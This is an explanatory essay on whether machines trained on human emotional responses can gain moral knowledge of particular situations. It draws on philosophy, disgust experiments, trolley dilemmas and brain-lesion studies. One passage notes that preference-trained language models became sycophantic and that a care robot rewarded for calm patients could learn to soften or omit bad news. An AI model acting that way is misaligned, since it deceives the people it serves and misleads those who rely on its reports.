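# Can emotional responses give machines moral knowledge of particular situations?

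## What is being proposed, and what would count as success?

One proposal for giving machines a sense of right and wrong is to train them on human emotional responses. People wince at a humiliation and grow angry at a betrayal, often before they can say what was bad about it. These responses show up in their questionnaire answers, facial expressions, pulse and writing. If feeling is part of how people tell right from wrong, a computer system that learns from enough of this data might be able to do so too, even in situations for which nobody has written a rule.

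That last possibility is the main attraction. The same act can be harmless in one place and seriously wrong in another, and a list of the circumstances that make the difference has no obvious end. Suppose a care robot in a hospital reads out a patient's test results, once in a private room with the door shut and once in a shared ward, where other patients can hear and the patient has not agreed to that. Only the second reading is wrong, and many people who picture it will feel something on the patient's behalf before they think of a word like "confidentiality". Knowing that the reading is wrong in the ward and fine in the private room is *contextual moral knowledge*: knowledge of what is right or wrong in a particular situation, including when the circumstances change the moral character of an act.

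One complication is that test results are sometimes bad. A patient who learns in the private room, gently and accurately, that her illness has come back may well weep, though nobody has wronged her. A patient in the ward may smile with relief on hearing that his results are fine, though the robot has just told a room of strangers what he was being tested for. A machine that treated distress as the sign of a wrong would mistakenly conclude that the first patient had been wronged and the second had not.

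### What an emotion is about

*Affect* is how pleasant or unpleasant a state of mind feels, together with how stirred up the person is. *Valence* is the pleasantness or unpleasantness alone, on a single scale. An *emotion* includes more than affect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), a hiker who meets a grizzly bear sees it as dangerous, has a racing heart and an unpleasant feeling, raises the eyelids, tends to flee and can attend to little else. Theorists have argued for over a century about which of these parts make the state fear. Christine Tappolet, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2025), sorts current theories by whether they put the feeling, the urge to act or the evaluation first, with hybrids in between. The proposal doesn't depend on which theory is right, because it requires only the ordinary case, in which an emotion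 is directed at something and combines affect with an evaluation of that thing.

Psychologists call this evaluation *appraisal*. Magda Arnold, who introduced the notion, suggested in 1960 that people appraise a situation as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear comes from appraising something as bad, not yet present and hard to avoid. People can appraise the same event differently, which explains why it can frighten one person but not another. Later work in the same tradition linked particular emotions to particular themes, such as anger to slights and sadness to losses.

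The hospital cases can involve different emotions about different things. The woman who weeps in the private room is sad about her health. A patient in the ward who notices that the patients in the other beds have gone quiet may be angry about what the robot did. Both might tick "very unpleasant" on a questionnaire.

An emotion is *fitting* when its object really has the quality that the emotion presents it as having. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who gave the idea its usual modern form, used envy as their example. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, your envy may be fitting, since she has something desirable that you lack, but it may still be ugly to feel. Fittingness depends on whether the emotion is accurate, not on whether one ought to indulge it. The weeping patient's sadness is fitting because she has suffered a loss. If she became furious at the robot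 for delivering the news, her indignation would be understandable but unfitting.

The proposal relies on the *moral emotions*, those tied to right and wrong or to the interests of other people, because an emotion like sadness can fit a situation that contains no wrong. Guilt, indignation, shame and gratitude are the usual examples. Anger is a borderline case, since people feel it at injustice and also at traffic. An emotion can also be *integral*, caused by the act being judged, or *incidental*, caused by something unrelated, such as a bad smell in the room.

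### From Hume to machine ethics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) traces the modern idea that we learn morals through our feelings to early eighteenth-century Britain, where the Earl of Shaftesbury and Francis Hutcheson argued that people have a moral sense. David Hume tried to explain how such a sense could work, starting from sympathy, by which he meant catching what another person feels. He thought that when we set aside our own interest and consider a character that tends to do people good, we feel a special kind of pleasure, which leads us to call the character virtuous. Hume saw that sympathy is strongest for friends and family and weak for strangers. He thought people correct for this by learning to judge from a point of view that others can share, because otherwise they would constantly contradict one another.

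Adam Smith made sympathy more a matter of imagination. We put ourselves in another person's place and notice whether we feel as they do. On his account, an act deserves blame when an impartial spectator would go along with the resentment of the people it affects. This test handles the hospital cases rather well. A bystander in the private room can enter fully into the patient's grief but will find no resentment to share, whereas the ward does give cause for resentment.

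Neither man let raw feeling settle the matter. Both wanted feeling that had gone through some correction for partiality, and a questionnaire or a heart monitor mostly collects the uncorrected kind. (Philosophers still dispute whether an emotion can be a source of moral knowledge even for the person who has it, and the researcher Kaj Sotala has more recently given an account of human values that likewise starts from feeling.)

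The question reached engineering through machine ethics, the field of building systems that make moral decisions. In 2009, the year he and Colin Allen published the book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach asked in an article, *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, whether robots will need simulated emotions to be adequate moral agents. He described two ways to build such a machine. In the top-down approach, engineers program in a moral theory or a set of rules. In the bottom-up approach, the machine tries things and learns from rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. Wallach thought either approach would need help from faculties beyond reasoning, including emotion. Learning from people's recorded feelings descends from the bottom-up approach. Wallach was not optimistic about that approach, because the learning algorithms of 2009 could not match even a very young child. That part of his argument is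 now out of date. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes early evaluations of language models as reflecting a leap in moral reasoning from 0 to something close to 1.

Wallach's question about simulated emotions concerns what happens inside the machine, and is easy to confuse with the question of what the machine can detect in us. Wallach (2007) had already separated the two, saying that many early systems would need no emotions of their own, but that a robot looking after elderly people at home would have to recognize confusion on their faces. Tappolet likewise lists whether artificial systems can have emotions separately from how reliably they detect ours. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, thought that a machine incapable of pain or empathy might respond badly to some kinds of moral challenge, but that many others can be met without empathy.

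The proposal concerns machines that learn from records of human emotion. Such a machine may feel nothing itself, and it can learn without observing anyone's face directly. For example, a care robot could learn from a large set of other people's ratings that a ward is the wrong place to give patients their test results, before meeting any patients.

### Five links from a situation to a verdict

Spelled out, the proposal is a chain:

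1. A situation arises, or someone describes one.
2. A person responds to it with feeling.
3. A trace of the response goes into storage. This is an *affective record*, whether a self-report, a facial expression, a bodily measurement or a description in words.
4. A model, meaning a computer system fitted to many such records, predicts how people would respond to a situation it has not met.
5. Someone, possibly the machine itself, draws a moral verdict from the prediction.

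A break at any one link can spoil the verdict even if the other four hold.

At the first link, the description may leave out what matters. A log entry that reads "results read aloud to patient" is the same for a private room and a ward, and no amount of learning will recover the difference from it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual tests of language models for the opposite problem, because they rely on prepackaged scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) argues that tidy vignettes do not test *moral sensitivity*, the ability to pick out those features, because real situations come as a noisy stream. A robot on a ward takes in curtains, trolleys and a television along with the woman in the next bed, and nobody has told it that her presence is what matters.

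The emotional response may itself be a poor guide. A nurse at the end of a night shift may feel nothing, a visitor may be amused, and the patient himself may be too relieved to care. Sympathy can also mislead because, as Hume observed, we feel more of it for people close to us. Incidental emotions can mislead because something unrelated to the situation caused them.

A rating records whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant but usually omits what it is about, which in the hospital case is what distinguishes grief from grievance. Bodily measurements may be no better. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in the 1920s that the visceral changes in fear and anger are indistinguishable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later research has not fully settled whether different emotions have distinct signatures in the body, face or brain.

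A model can fit its records well and still have learned the wrong thing. If most of the distressed patients in the data were on the cancer ward, it may have learned to recognise cancer wards rather than distress. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how language models trained to give answers people prefer began to favour what appeals to their evaluators over what is true, a tendency known as sycophancy. A hospital robot rewarded when patients look calm could likewise learn to soften bad news or leave it out.

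The final link differs in kind from the others, because better data will not fix it. Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is", and Wallach reports that some philosophers take this to mean that nobody can work out what is right from how people actually make decisions. Even if that goes too far, there is a gap between feelings and moral verdicts. In an objection to one psychological theory of moral judgement, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we do not think everything we dislike, or even everything that makes us angry, is morally wrong. Whoever builds the machine therefore has to get from somewhere a principle for which predicted feelings count towards a verdict and how much, and that principle is itself a moral view.

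### Three grades of success

People who ask whether a machine could "learn morality from emotions" may have any of three achievements in mind.

The least demanding proposal is for machines to predict what people will feel. A robot could predict that the patient in the private room is likely to weep, and researchers can check its predictions against people's facial expressions or self-reports.

A machine might also predict what people will call wrong. This is a separate skill from predicting feelings, because someone can feel dreadful without accusing anybody, as the weeping patient does, and people condemn many things without feeling much at the time. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, who gives emotion a large role in morality, allows that a particular judgement may simply apply a rule that took hold earlier because of emotion. Predictions of what people will call wrong are also straightforward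 to check against survey answers.

The most demanding achievement is to know what is wrong. Suppose staff at a hospital have always read results aloud on the wards, and patients have long since stopped minding. A machine that learned from the hospital's records would predict that patients will stay calm and that everyone will call the practice acceptable. Both predictions would be correct, but the practice might still be wrong. Only a very simple subjectivism rules this out, by defining "wrong for Mary" as whatever Mary would disapprove of. The standard reply is that if we all came to approve of slavery, it would still be wrong, and we would have become worse people.

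There is no agreed set of correct answers for testing this third achievement, and most tests stop at the second. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether language models match human judgements. The current literature tries to go further by using a distinction from Haas and colleagues (2026) in *Nature* between moral *performance*, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral *competence*, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises Haas and colleagues' worry as a "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

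Whether today's models count as morally competent depends a good deal on the definition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that they lack competence if the word implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. They do better on narrower measures. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* found that irrelevant noise changed how many moral features eight models listed but left the meaning of the lists much the same. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, frontier models wrote marking schemes for analyses of moral cases, and these captured 83–89% of the considerations in human-written schemes. That overlap is impressive, but it is still a measure of agreement with people.

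Competence in this sense is close to the third achievement but not identical to it. A machine could have stable commitments, reason from them consistently and still be mistaken about right and wrong, as people sometimes are. Predicting feelings may be enough for a robot that only has to notice when a patient needs a nurse. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), whose faculty include one of the *Nature* paper's authors, gives the allocation of organ transplants as a task for which one would want proof of competence first. A machine that reproduced what most people feel about the transplant candidates could do a great deal of harm.

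## What do emotions do when people judge right and wrong?

A visitor hears the hospital robot read out a stranger's diagnosis on the ward. She is angry and thinks the robot has done something wrong. Her anger may have come after this judgment, in which case a machine that recorded the anger would learn roughly what it could have learned by asking her. Or the anger may have come first and helped produce the judgment, in which case it may contain information she has not yet put into words. Less helpfully, a bad smell on the ward may have soured her mood, so that she would have condemned almost anything the robot did.

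Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, distinguish three claims in the research. The weakest is that emotions follow moral judgements, as when people see a wrong and get upset. A stronger claim is that emotions *amplify* moral judgements, so that shoplifting seems worse to somebody who already feels disgusted. The strongest is that emotions *moralize*, meaning that a flash of disgust can make people condemn an act that has nothing wrong with it. Avramova and Inbar called the evidence ample for the weakest claim, substantial for amplification and limited for moralization, though their verdict on amplification now seems too favourable.

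### Different wrongs, different feelings

Different wrongs tend to upset people in different ways, and this matters more for a machine than the fact that wrongdoing upsets people. In the studies that Avramova and Inbar review, people responded with contempt to breaches of a group's norms, with anger to violations of somebody's rights and with disgust to violations of purity, such as sexual taboos. Cannon and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's faces. Unfairness and impurity activated the muscles that express disgust, harm activated those that express anger, and stronger activity predicted harsher judgements afterwards. Chapman and colleagues found that the muscle that lifts the upper lip responded to foul drinks, to pictures of contaminants and to unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with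 nothing. The muscle's response also predicted who would refuse.

The findings about disgust can be interpreted in other ways. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, point out that people often say "disgusted" when they are partly angry, and may wrinkle their noses to signal disapproval without feeling sick. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) still treats as unresolved whether wrongdoing triggers physical disgust or whether "moral disgust" is only a figure of speech.

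Anger also seems to be more sensitive to circumstances than disgust. Russell and Giner-Sorolla found that when people learned that someone had committed a transgression unknowingly, they became less angry about it but no less disgusted. Suppose a nurse reads out a patient's results on the ward because a colleague has mistakenly told her that the patient agreed. Anyone who hears about the mistake should be less angry with her, because it affects how much she is to blame. Contextual moral knowledge consists largely of noticing details like this, so a machine might get more of it from records of anger than from records of disgust.

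None of these findings shows whether the feeling or the verdict comes first. The feeling may cause the verdict or follow from it, or both may come from the same quick appraisal of the situation.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known argument that intuition comes first. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) opposed a tradition, led by Lawrence Kohlberg, in which people reach moral judgements by reasoning and emotions are at most one of the things they take into account. In Haidt's *social intuitionist model*, a quick, automatic evaluation causes the judgement, and people usually reason afterwards to defend it.

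The model has six links. The visitor hears the diagnosis, recoils, and finds herself thinking that this is wrong, with no awareness of having worked it out (the intuitive judgement link). Her husband asks why she objects, so she looks for reasons, mostly ones that support her view (post hoc reasoning). She offers him the best one, confidentiality. Haidt thinks that if this convinces him, it does so by triggering an intuition of his own (reasoned persuasion). He may also come to agree without hearing any argument, simply because someone he trusts is appalled (social persuasion). Haidt added two links that he thought people use less often. The visitor might reason her way to a verdict that goes against her first intuition (reasoned judgement), or she might imagine being the next patient and have a new intuition that competes with the first (private reflection).

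Intuition is a broader category than emotion. Haidt counts moral emotions among the intuitions, and he thinks intuitions usually, but not always, involve some feeling. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) describes a rival school that traces fast moral intuitions to an unconscious "moral grammar". In that theory, emotion and conscious reasoning come only after the grammar has produced the verdict. Evidence that people judge quickly is therefore not enough to show that they judge by feeling.

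Haidt also stressed that he was describing how people judge, not how they ought to. He cited work by Jonathan Baron showing that following moral intuitions often leads to poor or even disastrous results in public policy. A machine that learned those intuitions perfectly would make the same mistakes.

### Julie and Mark

Haidt's paper opens with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and feel closer because of the secret. Most people who hear the story immediately say that the sex was wrong. In interviews that Haidt and two colleagues conducted in 2000, people brought up inbreeding and then remembered the contraception, or predicted emotional damage that the story had ruled out. Many eventually admitted that they could not explain their judgement, but they kept it. Holding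 on to a moral judgement without reasons to support it is called *moral dumbfounding*.

An earlier study by Haidt and others, with American and Brazilian participants, had supported the same conclusion. It used stories such as one about a family that eats its dead pet dog. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, but they usually still said the act was wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

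In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) looked for measurable signs of the effect. On a strict count, 20% and 16% of participants in two of their studies showed it. The figures rise to 32% and 24% when the count includes people who simply declared, in their own words, that the act was wrong. Earlier evidence was thin because, as they point out, the most cited demonstration had not appeared in peer-reviewed form and nobody had directly replicated it.

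Even the lower figures may be too high. The story tests for dumbfounding only if readers accept that nobody is harmed, and they have some reason to doubt that. Siblings who did this in real life would be taking a serious risk with their family, much as a drunk driver does even if he gets home without hitting anyone. The three studies in *Curious tale of Julie and Mark* found that participants tended not to believe the act was harmless. The experimenters could still manoeuvre participants into looking dumbfounded, but the participants later retracted the responses that made them look that way. Once the experimenters accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and the standards they judged by, the estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

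In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) tested 1,686 people to see the effects of cognitive load, a competing demand on attention. Load made people give fewer reasons and increased dumbfounding, but it did not change their verdicts. Haidt could say that the verdicts had never depended on the reasons, while his critics could say that people had reasons all along and load made them harder to bring to mind. The critics' reading is at least as good, and it is rather encouraging for the proposal to train machines on emotional responses, because if people have grounds they cannot always state, their reactions may record something their explanations leave out.

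### Why experimenters reached for bad smells

To test whether feelings change verdicts, an experimenter has to change the feeling without changing the act. This is very hard with an *integral* emotion, because the act causes it. To make the visitor angrier about the robot, the experimenter would have to make the robot's behaviour worse, and that alone could explain a harsher verdict. An *incidental* emotion avoids this problem, because the experimenter can induce it by unrelated means and see whether the verdict changes.

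Researchers came to favour disgust for these experiments. Landy and Goodwin explain that anger usually comes with a belief that somebody has committed an offence, whereas people can feel disgusted by a decaying corpse without blaming anyone. If disgust alone made people judge more harshly, that would be good evidence that feeling itself influences moral judgement.

In the earliest published experiment of this kind, in 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about offences such as bribery and theft, and rated the offences as more immoral when the story contained the word. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues found that people also gave harsher ratings after smelling a novelty fart spray. They tried three other methods: a filthy workspace, a film clip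 of a man searching a revolting toilet, and having people write about a disgusting experience of their own. These made ratings harsher only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

The most dramatic result came from a 2011 experiment on taste. Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a drink of Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive), fruit punch or water, and asked them to rate how wrong six acts were. The people who drank the bitters gave much harsher ratings, by *d* = 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so these effects were very large for something as minor as a bitter drink.

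Anger can also carry over from one case to another. Goldberg and colleagues showed people a video of a man beating up a teenager, then asked them about unrelated cases of negligence. Viewers recommended harsher punishments in those cases if they believed the attacker had escaped justice, but not if they believed he had been caught and punished, however angry they were. So even misplaced anger may respond to whether justice was done.

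Other experimenters failed to reproduce the disgust results. One team trained participants to feel disgust at the word "part", much as Wheatley and Haidt had done through hypnosis, but the participants' moral ratings didn't change. Another team repeated an experiment in which washing their hands after a disgusting film had softened people's judgements. The team found no such effect, though the repeat had a 99% chance of detecting one if it was real.

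### Fifty experiments and one very bitter drink

Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.11. On a hundred-point scale where ratings typically have a standard deviation of about 14 points, that would raise the average rating by a point and a half. The effect accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in moral judgements.

The published experiments gave a larger effect than the unpublished ones, which averaged close to zero. Results from small studies vary widely by chance, but they should fall about evenly on either side of the average. In the published literature, too many fell on the high side, as would happen if small studies that showed no effect had gone unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used a standard method that estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in. After it added ten, the effect disappeared. The correction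 is only an estimate, since it depends on studies nobody has seen.

Many of the experiments were also flawed because they could provoke annoyance or disapproval along with disgust. Someone who has to fill in a questionnaire at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for putting her there, and some viewers of the toilet clip disapprove of the man in it, a drug addict looking for his drugs. These reactions, rather than disgust, could have made participants' judgments harsher. Landy and Goodwin therefore regard 0.11 as an upper limit on the effect of disgust.

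Research on smells and tastes still looked promising, because they had stronger effects than pictures and films, while imagined disgust had almost none. Schnall and her colleagues replied to the meta-analysis by arguing that taste was especially powerful, but this claim rested largely on the Eskine experiment. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated that experiment in 11 studies at eight universities, with 1,137 participants. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance and submitted a video of its procedure for checking. Participants drank the liquid in one go, like a shot, and were told that the experimenters were studying the effects of arm movement. They found the bitters disgusting, rating them 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.4 for water.

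| Comparison | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Disgust against control, all 50 experiments (Landy and Goodwin) | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19) |
| Published experiments only | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) |
| Unpublished experiments only | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16) |
| Published experiments, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.10) |
| Bitter drink against water, original study | 1.09 |
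| Bitter drink against water, 11 replications (Ghelfi and colleagues) | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |
| Bitter drink against sweet drink, 11 replications | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09) |

The large effect had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. However, a second analysis, based on individual participants, did find the bitters group significantly harsher than the water group, by about three points out of a hundred. Among people who had not guessed what the study was about, the gap was four and a half points, but those who drank fruit punch were as harsh as those who drank bitters. If fruit punch has the same effect as bitters, disgust can't be the explanation. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that any effect may come from drinking something with a flavour.

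Incidental disgust may still affect some people and not others. Cameron, Payne and Doris (2013) studied *emotion differentiation*, the skill of telling one's own emotional states apart. According to Landy and Goodwin, they found that disgust made moral judgements harsher only in people who were bad at this. This makes sense, since a person who can tell her revulsion at a smell from her disapproval of a thief can disregard the smell when she judges him. However, too few experiments had measured the skill for Landy and Goodwin to test the idea across the literature. A later replication did not support a similar idea, that disgust sways people who attend closely to their bodies.

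### Can a feeling make a neutral act wrong?

Wheatley and Haidt's hypnotized participants also read about a student-council representative who picks topics for meetings that will stimulate discussion. Although he does nothing wrong, participants judged him more harshly when the story contained the word that made them feel disgusted. This result is some of the best evidence for moralization.

Landy and Goodwin found 13 studies that measured disgust's effect on judgements of neutral acts. The average effect was *d* = 0.21, larger than the effect on judgements of real offences. Ratings of innocent acts have more room to rise, which could explain the difference, but with so few studies it could also be due to chance. The six published studies averaged 0.33, and the seven unpublished ones averaged 0.14, with an interval that included zero. A small rise in the rating of a harmless act also doesn't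 mean that people were convinced it is wrong.

Shaun Nichols found that people treat disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting in one's glass at a dinner party, more like moral offences than like ordinary breaches of convention. He concluded that a rule backed by strong feeling becomes a moral rule. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the study and found a simpler explanation, which is that participants thought the spitting affected the other guests. Participants' belief that it had harmed somebody predicted their verdicts better than their disgust did. Royzman and colleagues add that people think tax evasion is immoral without feeling much about it, which is a problem for any theory that makes feeling essential to each moral judgement.

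In another experiment by Royzman's group, participants had to choose between a disgusting act (incest) and letting someone come to serious harm. Their beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their judgements better than the relative strength of their disgust and sympathy did, which suggests that they weren't simply following the stronger feeling.

People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of .23 between sensitivity to disgust and moral condemnation. Because this correlation compares different people, it is little help in working out how a passing feeling affects someone's judgement. The link may not be specific to disgust or to morality. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) reports that sensitivity to many kinds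 of feeling is associated with more extreme judgements on many kinds of question. Perhaps some people just react strongly to everything. If so, anyone who collects emotional responses should probably worry more about who the raters are than about passing influences such as a smell in the room.

### Reasoning, or feeling that has learned something?

The philosopher Joshua May thinks that results like these favour rationalism. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), he argues that moral judgement is mostly reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, about things like harm and intention. He holds that emotions often accompany or follow this reasoning, but that the evidence that they change moral verdicts by themselves is weak. On this account, when the visitor recoils at what she hears on the ward, she has already unconsciously registered that strangers are listening and that nobody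 asked the patient.

Peter Railton had already argued in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), whose title answers Haidt's, that affect is a learning system rather than a set of blind reflexes that reason has to supervise. It forms expectations from experience about what will go well or badly, revises them when they turn out wrong, and produces feelings based on them. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can point to a symptom, and her unease is worth attending to because she has seen thousands of patients before.

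The disgust experiments count less against this view than they may seem to. A bitter drink contains no information about shoplifting, so a person whose feelings worked as Railton says would have good reason to disregard it. If anything, the tiny effect suggests that people are quite good at keeping an unrelated bad taste from affecting how they judge a thief. The experiments are more of a problem for the idea that any slight feeling of disgust will change a moral judgment.

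It is not obvious how an experiment could distinguish May's account from Railton's, since both involve a fast process that takes in morally relevant details and that people cannot fully report. They differ over whether the feeling is part of this process or a result of it. On either account, the visitor's anger may contain information about what the robot did. Railton's account adds the condition that the feelings must come from people with relevant experience. Somebody who has never been in hospital may have a strong reaction to the scene on the ward that is based on very little experience.

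Heinzelmann and colleagues discuss emotional influences on judgement as responses to morally irrelevant features of a situation. This is a fair description of a bad smell's influence, but it is much less plausible for the visitor's anger, which the robot's indiscretion caused and which would fade if she learned that the patient had agreed to it. Integral emotions like hers may therefore carry moral information, though the experiments on smells and drinks could not test this. Incidental emotions are noise, but incidental disgust, at least, seems to affect judgement less than psychologists believed in 2013. The pooled experiments did not measure the effects of tiredness or a bad morning, which may well matter more on a real ward. Asking the visitor what she is angry about would help to separate these from her reaction to the robot.

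## What does the evidence from the brain and body add?

The disgust experiments gave people a feeling unrelated to the act they were judging. Taking away a related feeling would reveal more. Suppose the visitor heard the robot read out a stranger's diagnosis and understood everything about the scene, but felt nothing. Would she still think the robot had done something wrong? Nobody can arrange this in a laboratory, but a burst blood vessel or a tumour sometimes has a similar effect, badly damaging a person's concern for others while leaving their intelligence largely intact. Neuroscientists have asked people with such injuries to judge right and wrong, mostly using variations on one pair of imaginary cases.

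### The footbridge dilemma

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, you can hit a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the *footbridge dilemma*, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push him off so that his body stops the trolley. Most people say you should hit the switch but shouldn't push the stranger, although either act would kill one person and save five.

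The difference is surprisingly hard to explain with a principle. It doesn't seem to be explained by the fact that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the man on the side track just happens to be in the way. Suppose the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would kill them if the one man's body didn't stop it. Hitting the switch now uses him too, and most people still approve. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed a psychological explanation instead, that people judge the cases differently because the thought of pushing a man to his death upsets them more than the thought of hitting a switch.

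Greene developed this into a *dual-process theory* of moral judgement, in which quick emotional responses and slower, deliberate reasoning both produce verdicts and sometimes compete. In the footbridge case, emotion makes pushing seem forbidden, while reasoning favours it because it would save more lives. According to Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making*, he compares the moral brain to a camera with a manual mode and presets such as "portrait" and "landscape". Emotions are like the presets, which are fast and efficient but inflexible. Haidt thought people could reason their way past an intuition but seldom did, whereas Greene thinks reasoning regularly contributes to moral judgement.

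Researchers call approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. They call refusal "deontological", after theories based on duties and rights. The labels apply to the answers, whatever people's reasons for giving them.

Greene's team scanned nine people in each of two experiments while they judged 60 dilemmas. Some were "personal", like the footbridge case or throwing people off a sinking lifeboat, and others were "impersonal", like the switch case or keeping the money from a lost wallet. The rest, such as whether to take the bus or the train, had no moral content. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in three areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer, as though they first had to overcome a feeling. A later imaging study, *The neural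 bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene and colleagues, 2004), found that difficult personal dilemmas also activated areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control.

The scans are weaker evidence than they look. As Heinzelmann and colleagues point out, most brain regions contribute to more than one function, so an active region can at best make a particular mental process probable. One of Greene's three areas, the posterior cingulate, is also active when people remember their own past, and the personal dilemmas may simply have been easier to picture. The reaction times are weaker evidence still. When Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them in 2009, the delay disappeared once they excluded dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harm. People had rejected these so quickly that they brought down the average time for saying no.

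Even if the active areas reflect emotion, the judgement could have caused the emotion. To find out whether it also affects judgement, researchers needed to study people who lacked emotion.

### Patients who had lost the feeling

The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* is in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people with damage to this region on both sides, acquired as adults. Their intellect was generally intact, and earlier research suggested that people with such injuries can still state moral rules. But upsetting pictures did not produce the usual change in their *skin conductance*, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. A psychologist, using interviews and relatives' reports, rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy,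 embarrassment and guilt.

The patients judged 50 scenarios, as did 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The three groups gave similar answers to the impersonal dilemmas. They also agreed on eight of the personal ones, such as abandoning your baby because looking after it is a burden. All six patients rejected all eight acts. The groups differed on the 13 personal dilemmas that divided healthy people, such as smothering your baby to save other people. In all 13, a larger share of the patients approved of the harm. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group, though with six patients these figures are very uncertain.

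Other healthy volunteers had rated the acts in both sets of personal dilemmas as about equally emotional. If people needed to feel horrified to condemn a horrifying act, the patients should have had trouble with the abandoned baby too. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they relied on rules they already knew, such as that one shouldn't hurt people and that it is better to save more lives. Either rule is enough unless the two conflict, in which case most people's feelings help them decide. The patients had little to go on but the number of lives each choice would save.

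Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010), in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, measured skin conductance while people considered the dilemmas. Healthy people showed a response before they endorsed a personal harm, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. Among the healthy participants, those with stronger responses approved of such harms less often. This is the most direct evidence that the missing feeling and the unusual verdicts occur together. The response came before the answer, which is some reason to think it influenced the answer, although people may decide well before they press a button.

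Damage to this region also affects how people judge intentions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of research on brain injuries, reports that people with ventromedial damage judge mostly by outcomes and have trouble judging attempted and accidental harms. If a resentful porter tried to announce a patient's diagnosis over the hospital loudspeakers, not knowing they were switched off, most people would condemn him, but someone with ventromedial damage might be more lenient because nobody heard the announcement. But the trouble may not be purely emotional, since the review suggests that these patients struggle to take account of anything removed from their present experience, including what other people intend.

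People tend to call a side effect intentional when it is bad but not when it is good, a pattern known as the *Knobe effect*. If a chief executive starts a profitable programme that happens to harm the environment, most people say he harmed it intentionally. If the programme happens to help the environment, they don't say he helped it intentionally. *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect* (Starita, Degni and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patients with such lesions to 23 healthy people. On a scale from 0 to 10, the healthy group rated bad side effects 8.7 for intentionality and good ones 6.2. The patients' ratings, 7.0 and 6.3, did not reliably differ, although the patients could tell which effects were good and which were bad. When lives or health were at stake, the gap between moral ratings of good and bad side effects widened for the healthy group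 but not for the patients. An earlier study had found a normal Knobe effect in such patients, but it used only two scenarios and yes-or-no answers.

Starita and colleagues call the healthy pattern a bias, since the characters in these stories did not intend the side effects in either case. If this is right, feeling helps to produce a mistake that the patients are less prone to make. None of these studies has an independent way of checking which verdicts are correct, so the patients count as abnormal only because they differ from other people.

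### Patients with the opposite problem

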